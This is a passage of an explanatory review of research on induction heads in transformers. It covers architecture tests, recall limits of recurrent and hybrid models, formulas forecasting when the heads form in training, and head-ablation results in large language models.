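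The evidence is worse for language models. *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent on the same examples in Meta's LLaMA-7B. The two methods differed in how sensitive they were to the order of the examples and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. The difference in order sensitivity bears directly on the derivation, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

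The best defense of the theorem is that it never applied to such models, which have many layers, do not use linear attention, and learn from text instead of regression problems. This is true, but it also means that the theorem gives no prediction for language models, although the title *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* suggests a much broader result.

Results from toy models can still suggest ideas to test on language models. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on several interleaved series of numbers, with a label marking the point at which an earlier series resumed. The network learned to predict the second value after the label much earlier in training than the first, although one would expect it to learn to use the label to pick up the right series before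 learning to continue it. Further tests showed that it predicted the first value with a circuit that relies on the label, and the second with a separate circuit that mostly ignores the label and works from the values themselves.

Daniels and colleagues conjectured that language models also use different mechanisms to start a task and to continue it. They then tested this on saved training checkpoints of OLMo, a family of open language models, using a translation task with examples in the prompt. The models learned to produce the second token of the answer well before they learned to produce the first. The conjecture came from the toy model and could have failed. However, the first token of a translated word often reveals the second, so someone who knew nothing about the circuits might have predicted the same gap.

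## Changing the architecture to test what the circuit needs

An explanation of how a circuit works implies which architectures can contain it. Researchers can therefore test the explanation by adding a part that a network lacks or removing something the circuit needs. These experiments extend well beyond toy models, since many of the networks are trained on ordinary text. Some developers of large models have also cited the same reasoning for their design decisions.

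### Giving one layer what it lacks

To complete "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs" with "Dursley", the induction circuit needs the key at "Dursley" to encode the "Mrs" before it. In a standard transformer, only an earlier attention layer can put that information there.

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that a one-layer model should manage without the extra layer if its keys already contained the previous token. They built a "smeared key" architecture, in which each head replaces its key at position *j* with a mixture:

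new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. At 1, the head is an ordinary one. At 0.1, the key at "Dursley" is one tenth its own key and nine tenths the key at "Mrs", so the query from the second "Mrs" matches it. The head still copies from the unmixed stream at "Dursley", so it raises the probability of the right word.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, as measured by token-loss difference, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Olsson and colleagues added that deeper models might go through it earlier. They expected some of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time if induction heads were only one of several major causes.

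The one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it sooner than they had without the change. This is one of the clearest advance predictions in the literature, because there would be little reason to build this architecture without the theory, and someone who didn't know about the circuit would hardly expect one extra number per head to make such a difference. However, the theory predicted only the direction of these effects, not how much in-context learning the one-layer models would gain or how much sooner the deeper models would develop it.

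Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where the modification has less effect. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain from context, which leaves open what else larger models use. Smeared keys may also help any computation that needs the previous token, so the experiment is weaker evidence for induction specifically than the ablations in small models.

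Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Baichuan extended this idea in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*. They let each head mix both its keys and its values (the content it copies) with those of the previous token, which adds four numbers per head. An induction head corresponds to an unshifted value and a fully shifted key, the extreme case of a smeared key. On random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, one such layer learned induction perfectly and much faster than two standard layers. Four standard layers learned no faster than two.

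The change did not help with a task that required memorising which token follows a given pair. Xu and colleagues say they had no reason to expect it to, since they designed it for induction. They then trained models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters and report better performance or faster convergence than with standard attention. The toy result tests the circuit quite directly, but the results from the larger models support the design more than the explanation, because access to neighbouring tokens could improve a language model in several ways.

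### How large a single layer would have to be

A one-layer transformer cannot contain the two-head circuit, but it might still solve the same task by some other method. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that any such method needs a very large layer. They measure size as the number of heads *h* times the embedding dimension *m* times the number of bits *p* used for each number, and show that

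h × m × p ≥ c × n

where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant. If the input doubles in length, the minimum size doubles too. With two layers, *h* and *m* can stay fixed while *p* grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

The proof involves two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which one. They write a sequence in which her bits alternate with his markers. He puts a question mark before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. If her bits are 1, 0, 1 and he wants the second, the sequence is 0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?, with her bits in bold. A model that can do induction finds the earlier question mark and outputs the token after it, which is the bit Bob wants.

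In a single layer, each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore add up the contribution of her tokens without seeing Bob's, and send him the total for each head. Bob adds the contribution of his own tokens and reads off the answer. The length of her message is proportional to *h* × *m* × *p*. Bob can recover any of her *k* bits from it, so it must contain at least *k* bits, which gives the bound. The argument fails for two layers, and for smeared keys, because the key at one of Alice's tokens then also depends on the marker before it, which she doesn't know.

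The theorem predicts how the required size grows, but it doesn't help much in forecasting what a particular model can do. A layer with 32 heads, an embedding dimension of 4,096 and 16-bit numbers has a size of about two million on this measure, so the bound doesn't rule out induction over a few thousand tokens. When ordinary one-layer models fail on texts of 512 tokens, the more likely reason is that training doesn't find whatever solution might exist. Later theory has mostly strengthened the positive half of the result. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even if the head has to match several preceding tokens instead of one, whereas an earlier construction with one head per layer used three.

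### Models with a fixed-size memory

Alice's message is a summary of limited size, written before anyone knows what the question will be. Some language models have to work from such a summary all the time. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text and each new token costs more to process. Recurrent models, including a family called state space models, avoid this cost by keeping a state of fixed size, which they update with each token:

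new state = u(old state, new token)

Mamba is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a prompt contains a phone book and ends by asking for one person's number. An attention head can look back for that person's name after the question gives it. A recurrent model like Mamba must already have stored the number, along with all the others, in a state of fixed size, however long the phone book is.

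Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this intuition into a bound for copying random strings. If the state can take *S* different values and there are D^L possible strings of length *L* from an alphabet of *D* tokens, then

probability of a correct copy < S / D^L

A model whose state is ten bits too small to hold a string will copy it correctly less than once in 1,024 attempts. A two-layer transformer can provably copy strings whose length is exponential in its size. It does this by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and copying what came next, much as an induction head does.

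The bound gives an exact number, but real models have states large enough that it does not limit them. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. It was unclear whether recurrent models would learn to use that capacity, and on that question the theory predicted only the direction of the effect, not its size.

They trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. When models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

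Another experiment tested the memory explanation by having the models find a short sequence in a text and output what followed it. When the sequence was given after the text, the recurrent models did badly on texts longer than those in training. When it was given before the text, they did perfectly, because they could scan for it and ignore everything else. The memory explanation implies this reversal, while a general claim that transformers handle long texts better does not.

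The weakness also appeared in models pretrained on ordinary text. Given a phone book with 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters answered more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text than transformers of the same size, so anyone ranking the models by average loss would have predicted the opposite.

### What synthetic recall tests predicted

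Work on induction heads had already led researchers who design alternatives to attention to test new architectures for recall. If in-context learning depends on recalling earlier pairs, a recall test on a small network, which takes little compute, should show whether an architecture is promising. The usual test listed random pairs, such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", and then gave a single query, such as "A", for which the correct answer was "4".

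Gated convolutions got perfect scores on this test at most lengths. These layers combine earlier tokens with weights that depend on how far back each token is, then multiply the result by another transformation of the input. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the convolutional ones were still worse than transformers, by up to 2.1 points of perplexity (e to the power of the average loss, so lower is better).

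On average, 82 per cent of the gap came from the 6.4 per cent of tokens that completed a pair of words seen earlier in the same text but rare in training. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a convolutional model 20 times its size. Recall does matter, but the designers' forecast from the synthetic test was wrong.

Arora and colleagues traced the failure to the test's design, which had one query in a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text requires many recalls, at unpredictable distances and with a large vocabulary. To pass their replacement test, which has many queries, the convolutional models needed a width at least equal to the sequence length, while a width of 64 was enough for attention at every length they tried, up to 512. They devised this test after seeing the gap in real text,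 so it explains that gap after the fact rather than predicting it.

They did derive a new prediction from it. If missing recall causes the gap, adding a little attention should close most of it, provided the model applies that attention to tokens that need recall. To test this, they added attention to three layers of a convolutional model and switched it on only for tokens that had already occurred in the text. As a control, they switched it on for random tokens.

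| Perplexity on recall tokens | Smaller models (125–168 million parameters) | Larger models (354–365 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 8.68 | 5.98 |
| With attention at random tokens | 5.33 | 6.17 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Transformer | 2.16 | 1.98 |

Arora and colleagues predicted where attention would be useful, then measured how much of the gap it closed. The contrast with the control makes this a good causal test, although random attention did help the smaller model.

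Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) ran a broader set of synthetic tests in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*. They scored 21 architectures on six tasks, including recall with noise, selective copying and compression, using two-block networks that took minutes to train. They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Across successive improvements to one convolutional architecture, perplexity fell almost linearly as the average score on the six tasks rose, for every training budget.

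This is useful to a designer choosing which variant to train at scale. But the line was fitted to the large models' results, so the tests don't predict perplexity from the mechanism alone. The correlation was noisier between architecture families, where a developer choosing between attention and an alternative would most need it. The ranking also depended on how the text was divided up. When the models read single bytes instead of tokens, transformers did worse than all the alternatives, including those with no attention.

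### Adding attention back

In the largest early comparison, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a transformer, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens (*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, 2024). On the phone-book task, the transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, the full length of its training texts. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, as one would expect from a memory that compresses what it stores. Training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens did not remove the weakness.

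A second weakness turned out to be temporary. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 17 points below the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with five solved examples in the prompt. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was 1.37 points. Even early on, the Mamba models did about as well as the transformer when the test scored the text of each answer without listing the options. The early gap therefore came from difficulty matching answers to their letters rather than from missing knowledge. The fixed-memory argument correctly predicted trouble with both tasks but gave no way to tell which weakness would last.

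A hybrid with just 4 attention layers out of 56 scored higher than the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A version trained further on long texts could look up numbers perfectly in phone books of over 150,000 tokens. Yet adding five examples to the MMLU prompt raised the hybrid's score by only 2.14 points, compared with 4.38 for the transformer and 1.45 for Mamba-2. The hybrid was better overall mainly because it scored higher without examples, so its success does not show that four attention layers fully replace a transformer's in-context learning.

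The circuit theory predicts that a hybrid needs some attention, but not how much. Poli and colleagues found that it worked best when attention made up 25 per cent of the layers, or 10 per cent if they also counted memory use. Waleffe and colleagues found the lowest loss at about 8 per cent. Both groups got their figures by training many models and comparing them. The difference may be due to the other layers, which were convolutions in Poli's models and Mamba-2 in Waleffe's.

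By 2026, hybrids had moved past the experimental stage. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H among the larger ones. The paper's own 7-billion-parameter model, from the Allen Institute for AI, closely matches the institute's earlier Olmo 3, except that recurrent layers replace three quarters of the attention layers. It reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. On RULER, which tests recall and tracking in long texts, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3.

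That comparison overstates the benefit of the recurrent layers. About eight of the 14 points came from a different method of extending the model to long texts. With the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9. The recurrent layers also replaced attention layers that were limited to a window of recent tokens, not full attention layers. Still, they improved long-range recall, when a reader of the copying studies might have expected them to damage it. The copying results concern models with *no* attention, so they don't support a forecast that recall will decline steadily as attention layers are removed.

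Merrill and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect an improvement. They prove that a hybrid can solve certain problems related to running computer code that neither transformers nor the hybrid's recurrent layers can solve alone. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious why this should raise scores on an exam like MMLU, and offer a further theory to explain it. Their theory correctly predicted an improvement, but the figure of 49 per cent comes from measurement.

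### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, moved the other way. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a method that takes less compute, but its later M2 model uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) explained the change in October 2025 and referred to induction heads by name. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, the head of pretraining, recalls that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, and that smaller hybrids had confirmed this. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several separate facts.

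MiniMax then developed proxy measures for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun did not know whether the match would hold at an even larger scale. The technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), calls the correlation between such measures and real performance "fragile". The convolutional models had the same problem two years earlier, when they passed a recall test that was easier than recall in ordinary text.

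Induction heads come into a separate attempt to make M2 cheaper. MiniMax took a model that it had already partly trained with full attention and converted some of its attention to a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. It then continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The technical report compares the two versions at the scale of M2, which has 230 billion parameters:

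| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| In-context learning tasks (HELMET) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt (MTOB, one direction) | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The circuit implies that performance should drop most on long prompts, because a head that cannot attend beyond its window cannot copy from there. It doesn't imply the specific figures, a loss of 18 points at 128,000 tokens and none at 32,000.

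Sun says that many long-range attention patterns, including those of induction heads and retrieval heads (which fetch a particular piece of information from far back in the text), had formed early in pretraining, and that later training could hardly change them. In principle, MiniMax could have found these heads and left them with full attention, but Sun says it is "nearly impossible to discover them all from human priors", that is, from what people would think to look for. This remark is about the sliding-window attempt, not the earlier trouble with Lightning Attention.

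Sun's account is unusually direct about the limits of circuit knowledge in a very large model. MiniMax knew of two relevant kinds of head and how to search for them, but did not trust the search enough to base the architecture on it. Sun doesn't say how many heads the team found or how much of the loss those heads accounted for, so outsiders can't check the diagnosis. The explanation also came only after the conversion had failed.

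Other developers have had more success with sliding windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes hybrids that matched or surpassed models with full attention in every layer, once each head had a learned option to give little or no attention to any token. Sun had specifically denied that the lack of such an option was the problem at MiniMax. According to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*, MiniMax was preparing in May 2026 to replace full attention in its next model.

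The results may differ so much because the windows affect which heads form in the first place. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) tracks the two strongest retrieval heads in the full-attention layers of several hybrids throughout training. These heads began to receive a substantial training signal much earlier with small windows than with large ones. The paper attributes this to large windows already covering most of the useful distances, so that the full-attention layers gain little from learning retrieval. The hybrid with a window of 2,048 tokens also ended up with noticeably fewer strong retrieval heads in those layers. Someone who knew only that retrieval heads need access to distant tokens would probably have chosen the larger window to protect them.

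## Forecasting when induction heads form in training

The main evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning in large models is that they form during the phase change, when the token-loss difference jumps. Olsson and colleagues place the phase change roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, though for their small models they also give a range of 1 to 3 billion. If the heads cause the jump, forecasting when they form would also forecast when a model will become much better at using its context. A formula now predicts when the heads form, using only two settings that developers choose before training starts.

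### Two changes in one window

More than 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference develops in that window, and Olsson and colleagues reasonably argue that the two changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models. But a third change could cause both. For example, the model might learn to pass information between layers, which would also make other combinations of heads possible.

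Olsson and colleagues ruled out some outside causes. The small models went through the same change on a different dataset, and the one reduction in weight decay came too late to explain it. The learning rate is harder to rule out, because in the small models it was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. The models are also less independent than their number suggests. The researchers trained each one only once, and models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order.

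For the six full-scale models, "at the same time" is a loose description. Olsson and colleagues saved a snapshot of each small model about every 50 million tokens, but they saved the full-scale models only when the number of training steps had doubled. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later, so they have at most one snapshot of each full-scale model from inside the window, and two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

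Later work shows that attention doesn't reorganise all at once. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters through training. In two of them, attention sinks (heads that put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is) became common only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as induction heads needed. This counts against a single cause for every change in attention, but mechanisms more closely related to induction could still form when induction heads do.

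### A formula with two settings

At each weight update, a model in training processes a batch of *B* sequences, each *C* tokens long. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size *B* from 4 to 512 and the context length *C* from 4 to 2,048. At each checkpoint they recorded the attention score of the model's best induction head on repeated random tokens. This score stays low at first, then climbs steeply and levels off. They fitted three straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the moment when induction heads form.

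They added six models from Pythia, an open family with many early checkpoints, and left out the runs with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, in which no induction heads formed. A regression on the remaining 35 models gave

tokens before induction heads form = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, B^0.63 is 5.74 and C^0.38 is 13.9, so the heads should form after about 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, the two factors are 78.8 and 18.1, and the answer is about 0.82 billion.

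The second model needs 18 times as many tokens but only about 390 updates, compared with 2,800 for the first, because each of its updates covers 128 times as much text. According to the formula, doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by 55 per cent, and doubling the context length raises it by 30 per cent.

The formula has no term for model size. Aoyama and colleagues included one at first, but its coefficient was almost exactly zero across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. However, they trained nothing larger than 350 million themselves, and all six Pythia models used the same batch size (1,024) and context length (2,048), so the formula makes the same forecast for every model in the study above 350 million. The results are decent evidence that size doesn't matter at that one setting, but they can't show that the exponents hold for large models.

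### How good the fit is

Predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = 0.986 across the 35 models, but this overstates how well the formula predicts, for two reasons. First, the formula was fitted to those same 35 models. Second, a token count is the number of updates multiplied by the tokens per update. Tokens per update is known in advance and varies about 4,000-fold, so even a formula that predicted the same number of updates for every model would produce a strong correlation.

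Aoyama and colleagues report a better test in an appendix. They split the models into five groups, fitted the formula to four and predicted the number of updates for the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The held-out R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 and averaged 0.85. This is a good result, but the held-out models had much the same range of settings as the others, so it gives little evidence of how well the formula predicts outside that range.

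They also repeated six of the settings with two more random seeds. Runs with the same settings agreed closely. Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to each seed instead of testing the original version, but their averages can be set beside its forecasts:

| Batch size and context length | Updates forecast by the formula | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 and 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
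| 16 and 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 and 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 and 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 and 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

This is a lenient test, since one run in each average was already part of the fit. The forecasts are mostly within about a third of the result, which is impressive for such a simple rule, but they overestimate how much larger contexts and batches reduce the number of updates. Going from a context of 1,024 to 2,048 should have cut updates by 35 per cent but cut them by only 11, and going from a batch size of 128 to 512 should have cut them by 40 per cent but cut them by only 16. Aoyama and colleagues also noticed this levelling off with large batches. They suggest that beyond some size a bigger batch hardly improves the quality of an update, so the number of updates needed stops falling.

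The formula can be tested on the models of Olsson and colleagues, which were not part of the study. Their small models processed about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the batch size was about 128. The formula predicts that induction heads form at 0.37 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues report 1 to 3 billion, so the forecast is too early by a factor of at least 2.7. Some of the gap may come from how formation is defined, because the formula dates the start of the rise. The learning rate probably contributed too, since it was only a quarter of the way through its warm-up at 0.37 billion tokens and the formula has no term for it. The context of 8,192 tokens is also four times the longest in the fit.

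Xu's results appear to fit the formula even less well, but Xu used a much stricter criterion than the start of a rise, counting a head only if it gave the right token at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline. One of the models, OLMo 1B, processed about 2.1 million tokens per update, much like Pythia, so by the formula the heads should have formed before it had seen a billion tokens. Xu dates its induction circuit to 23 billion, even though there were earlier checkpoints at 2 and 10 billion. OLMoE, a related model, already had the circuit at its earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public family with early enough checkpoints, so outsiders can hardly test the formula without training their own models.

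### What the text has to contain

The formula assumes that induction heads will form, which depends on the training text. A head that completes A B ... A with B is useful only if tokens recur and tend to be followed by the same token when they do. Aoyama and colleagues measure these two conditions separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context, and reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, while B is followed by a different token and F by none, so the reliability is 0.5.

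They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, set the frequency and reliability of its repetitions, and trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations. Induction heads formed in some and not in others, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two groups:

minimum reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form, the reliability must be at least 0.20 if half of all tokens are repeats, and about 0.37 if only a tenth are. Reliability matters more than frequency, with 2.65 times the weight in the fitted model. For example, induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5 but not when the two values were swapped, although 5 per cent of tokens start a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense for a copying mechanism, because when repeated tokens are common but their successors are unreliable, a head that copies the old successor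 is usually wrong.

The boundary does not hold as a numerical rule for real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, stretches of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. The boundary would require a reliability of 0.30, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 did form induction heads. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven. A name or technical term may be followed by the same token many times in one document, while most other repeated words are followed by something new. The generated text applied the same rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is a sensible way to imitate language.

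A further experiment used artificial languages to test what else matters. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only if the language had three properties of natural text: each token influenced the next, tokens fell into categories, and a few tokens were very common while most were rare. Far from the boundary, the last two properties made no difference. When tokens did not influence their successors, the attention score showed no induction heads even with very high repetition, but other measures, including whether the model completed repeated sequences, did show induction-like behaviour. Aoyama and colleagues can't explain why the measures disagree. Induction heads should not form at all if copying never helps predict the next token, and other researchers have tested this directly.

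### Do longer contexts speed up or delay induction?

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about context length. They trained small transformers to recall a token's partner from a list of pairs, which an induction head can do. The training time before the ability appeared followed

time = 0.55 × V^0.79 × P^2.25

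where V is the number of different tokens and P the number of pairs in the list (R² = 0.982). Doubling the length of the list therefore makes the model wait almost five times as long.

The direction of this effect follows from how attention learns. At the start of training, a head spreads its attention evenly, so in a list of 100 tokens the relevant one gets about a hundredth of the weight. A longer list weakens the signal that this token matters. Zucchet and colleagues worked this out in a simplified model with one attention pattern, where the delay grows roughly in proportion to length. They had not predicted an exponent as high as 2.25, and suggested afterwards that it arises because an induction head needs two attention patterns that develop together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a proof that a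 minimal version of the circuit takes time to form that grows as the square of the number of pairs.

Part of the conflict comes from the units. In the formula for language models, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates needed to form induction heads by 35 per cent but raises the number of tokens needed by 30 per cent. Longer contexts delay induction heads in both studies when training is measured in tokens, but the studies still disagree when it is measured in updates.

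Aoyama and colleagues propose that a longer context puts more tokens into each update and contains more repeated pairs, both of which should make induction emerge sooner. It also makes the right token harder to find, which should delay induction. On this view, the first two effects outweigh the third in ordinary text, while the list task mainly isolates the third.

The argument about tokens per update is convincing. A language model learns from its prediction of every token, so a sequence twice as long gives it twice as many predictions to learn from. The list task has one query per sequence, so a longer list only adds distractors.

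The evidence on repetition is mixed. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the queried token within a list could make the ability appear after a quarter as much training. But when Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of text passages that contained repeated pairs, more repetition made the attention score rise more steeply without clearly changing when the rise began. They compared only a handful of models, and the trend was towards earlier formation, so they may have missed a real effect.

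If the account is right, a longer context should eventually stop helping, while finding the right token keeps getting harder. Aoyama and colleagues saw a possible sign of this with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, where the longest contexts seemed to delay induction heads even when measured in updates. They don't know whether this happens in general or whether harder retrieval is the cause. Lengthening the context while keeping the tokens per update and the rate of repetition constant would be one way to find out.

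### A forecast that does not use the circuit

The formula gives a magnitude, which few predictions about language models do, and it can be applied before training starts. But none of it is derived from the circuit. The previous-token head, the matching and the copying determine what to measure, and the exponents come from a regression on batch size and context length. The same procedure would work for any ability that appears abruptly, whether or not anyone understood it. Nguyen and Reddy, by contrast, derived their exponent for a small classification network partly from equations for the attention head, and then checked it.

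This matters most for extrapolation, because a regression alone gives no reason to expect the same exponents outside the range of the data. A training run with a batch size of 2,048 and a context of 8,192 uses about 17 million tokens per update, eight times the largest value in the fit. For this run, the formula predicts induction heads after 2.1 billion tokens, which is only 128 updates. If the number of updates instead levels off at around 800, as the runs with large batches suggest it might, induction heads would form after more than 13 billion tokens. Nobody has published a test at this scale. The formula also assumes that the settings stay fixed, but developers may change them during training, as Olsson and colleagues did when they increased the tokens per update partway through for their two largest models.

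Correctly predicting when induction heads form is not enough to predict when the associated behaviour appears. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a separate formula, with different exponents, to the point at which models start to complete repeated random sequences correctly. For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, it gives about 150 million tokens, more than three times the 46 million at which the heads begin to form. For a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, the two points are much closer, at 0.95 and 0.82 billion tokens. Completing these sequences is literal copying, the behaviour most closely tied to the circuit. The study did not measure few-shot accuracy, which may depend on other heads.

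The induction heads that form early may not be the ones the finished model uses. Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those present at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both. Some of the early heads had turned into attention sinks, and other heads had become induction heads later.

A model that forms induction heads earlier is not necessarily better. With the context length fixed at 1,024, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads formed after fewer updates when batches were larger, though this changed little beyond a batch size of 128. The final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse, because every model trained on the same billion tokens and those with larger batches had fewer updates to learn everything else.

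## Disabling heads in trained language models

Ablation, or disabling heads, tests whether a trained model needs its induction heads, which the timing of their formation doesn't show. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that induction heads supply most in-context learning. If they do, disabling them should remove more than half of it, in a model with billions of parameters as well as in one with two layers, and disabling the same number of other heads should do much less damage. The team had not ablated heads in any large model at the time, so later ablations are a fair test of a rough quantitative prediction made in advance.

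### Small models and literal copying

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning, as measured by token-loss difference, in small models without MLP layers from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Disabling the heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but the evidence that induction heads produce most of it was weaker in those models.

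They left out the full-scale models because disabling every head in turn would have taken too much compute, about 10,000 times as much for a model 1,000 times larger. But a few runs are enough to test the hypothesis, one with the induction heads disabled and some with random heads disabled. Later researchers took this approach.

Literal copying is the behaviour closest to the circuit. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a test of it on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again, and the researchers measured how much better the model predicted the second copy than the first. Disabling the five heads that behave like induction heads removed 60.8 per cent of this gain. Disabling 30 heads that the researchers had chosen from the weights alone removed 94.7 per cent, while disabling matched random groups removed a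 median of 1.9 per cent. The prediction holds here, but about a third of the gain depended on heads that have almost no effect when tested one at a time and that a search for induction heads would miss.

Larger models also use induction heads spread across their layers. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) examines models' tendency to follow a repeated item with whatever came after it earlier. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models, disabling induction heads throughout the network weakened this tendency more than disabling the same number in only the upper or lower half.

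### Few-shot accuracy without the top induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured how disabling induction heads affects few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model they disabled the 1 or 3 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores by replacing their outputs with averages. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

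Their tasks used meaningless labels, so the model had to learn them from the prompt. In one task, strings that repeat a pair of letters, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo" and random strings had the label "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". No example shared a word with the query, so matching identical words was not enough. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies in per cent were:

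| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction heads disabled | 1% random | 3% induction heads disabled | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, words | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, words | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Guessing gives about 50 per cent, so the full Llama model scores 41.3 points above chance on the letter task. Disabling about 30 induction heads removes 39.8 of those points. In InternLM2-20B, the same treatment removes 15.6 of the 38.1 points above chance on the letter task, or 41 per cent, and only 14 per cent of the above-chance score on the word task. Induction heads clearly matter in both models, but on these two tasks they account for most of the ability only in Llama, the smaller model. The difference may not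 be due to size, since the models also differ in their training. On a version of the word task with four labels and 20 examples, disabling 3 per cent of heads lowered both models' scores by about 36 or 37 points.

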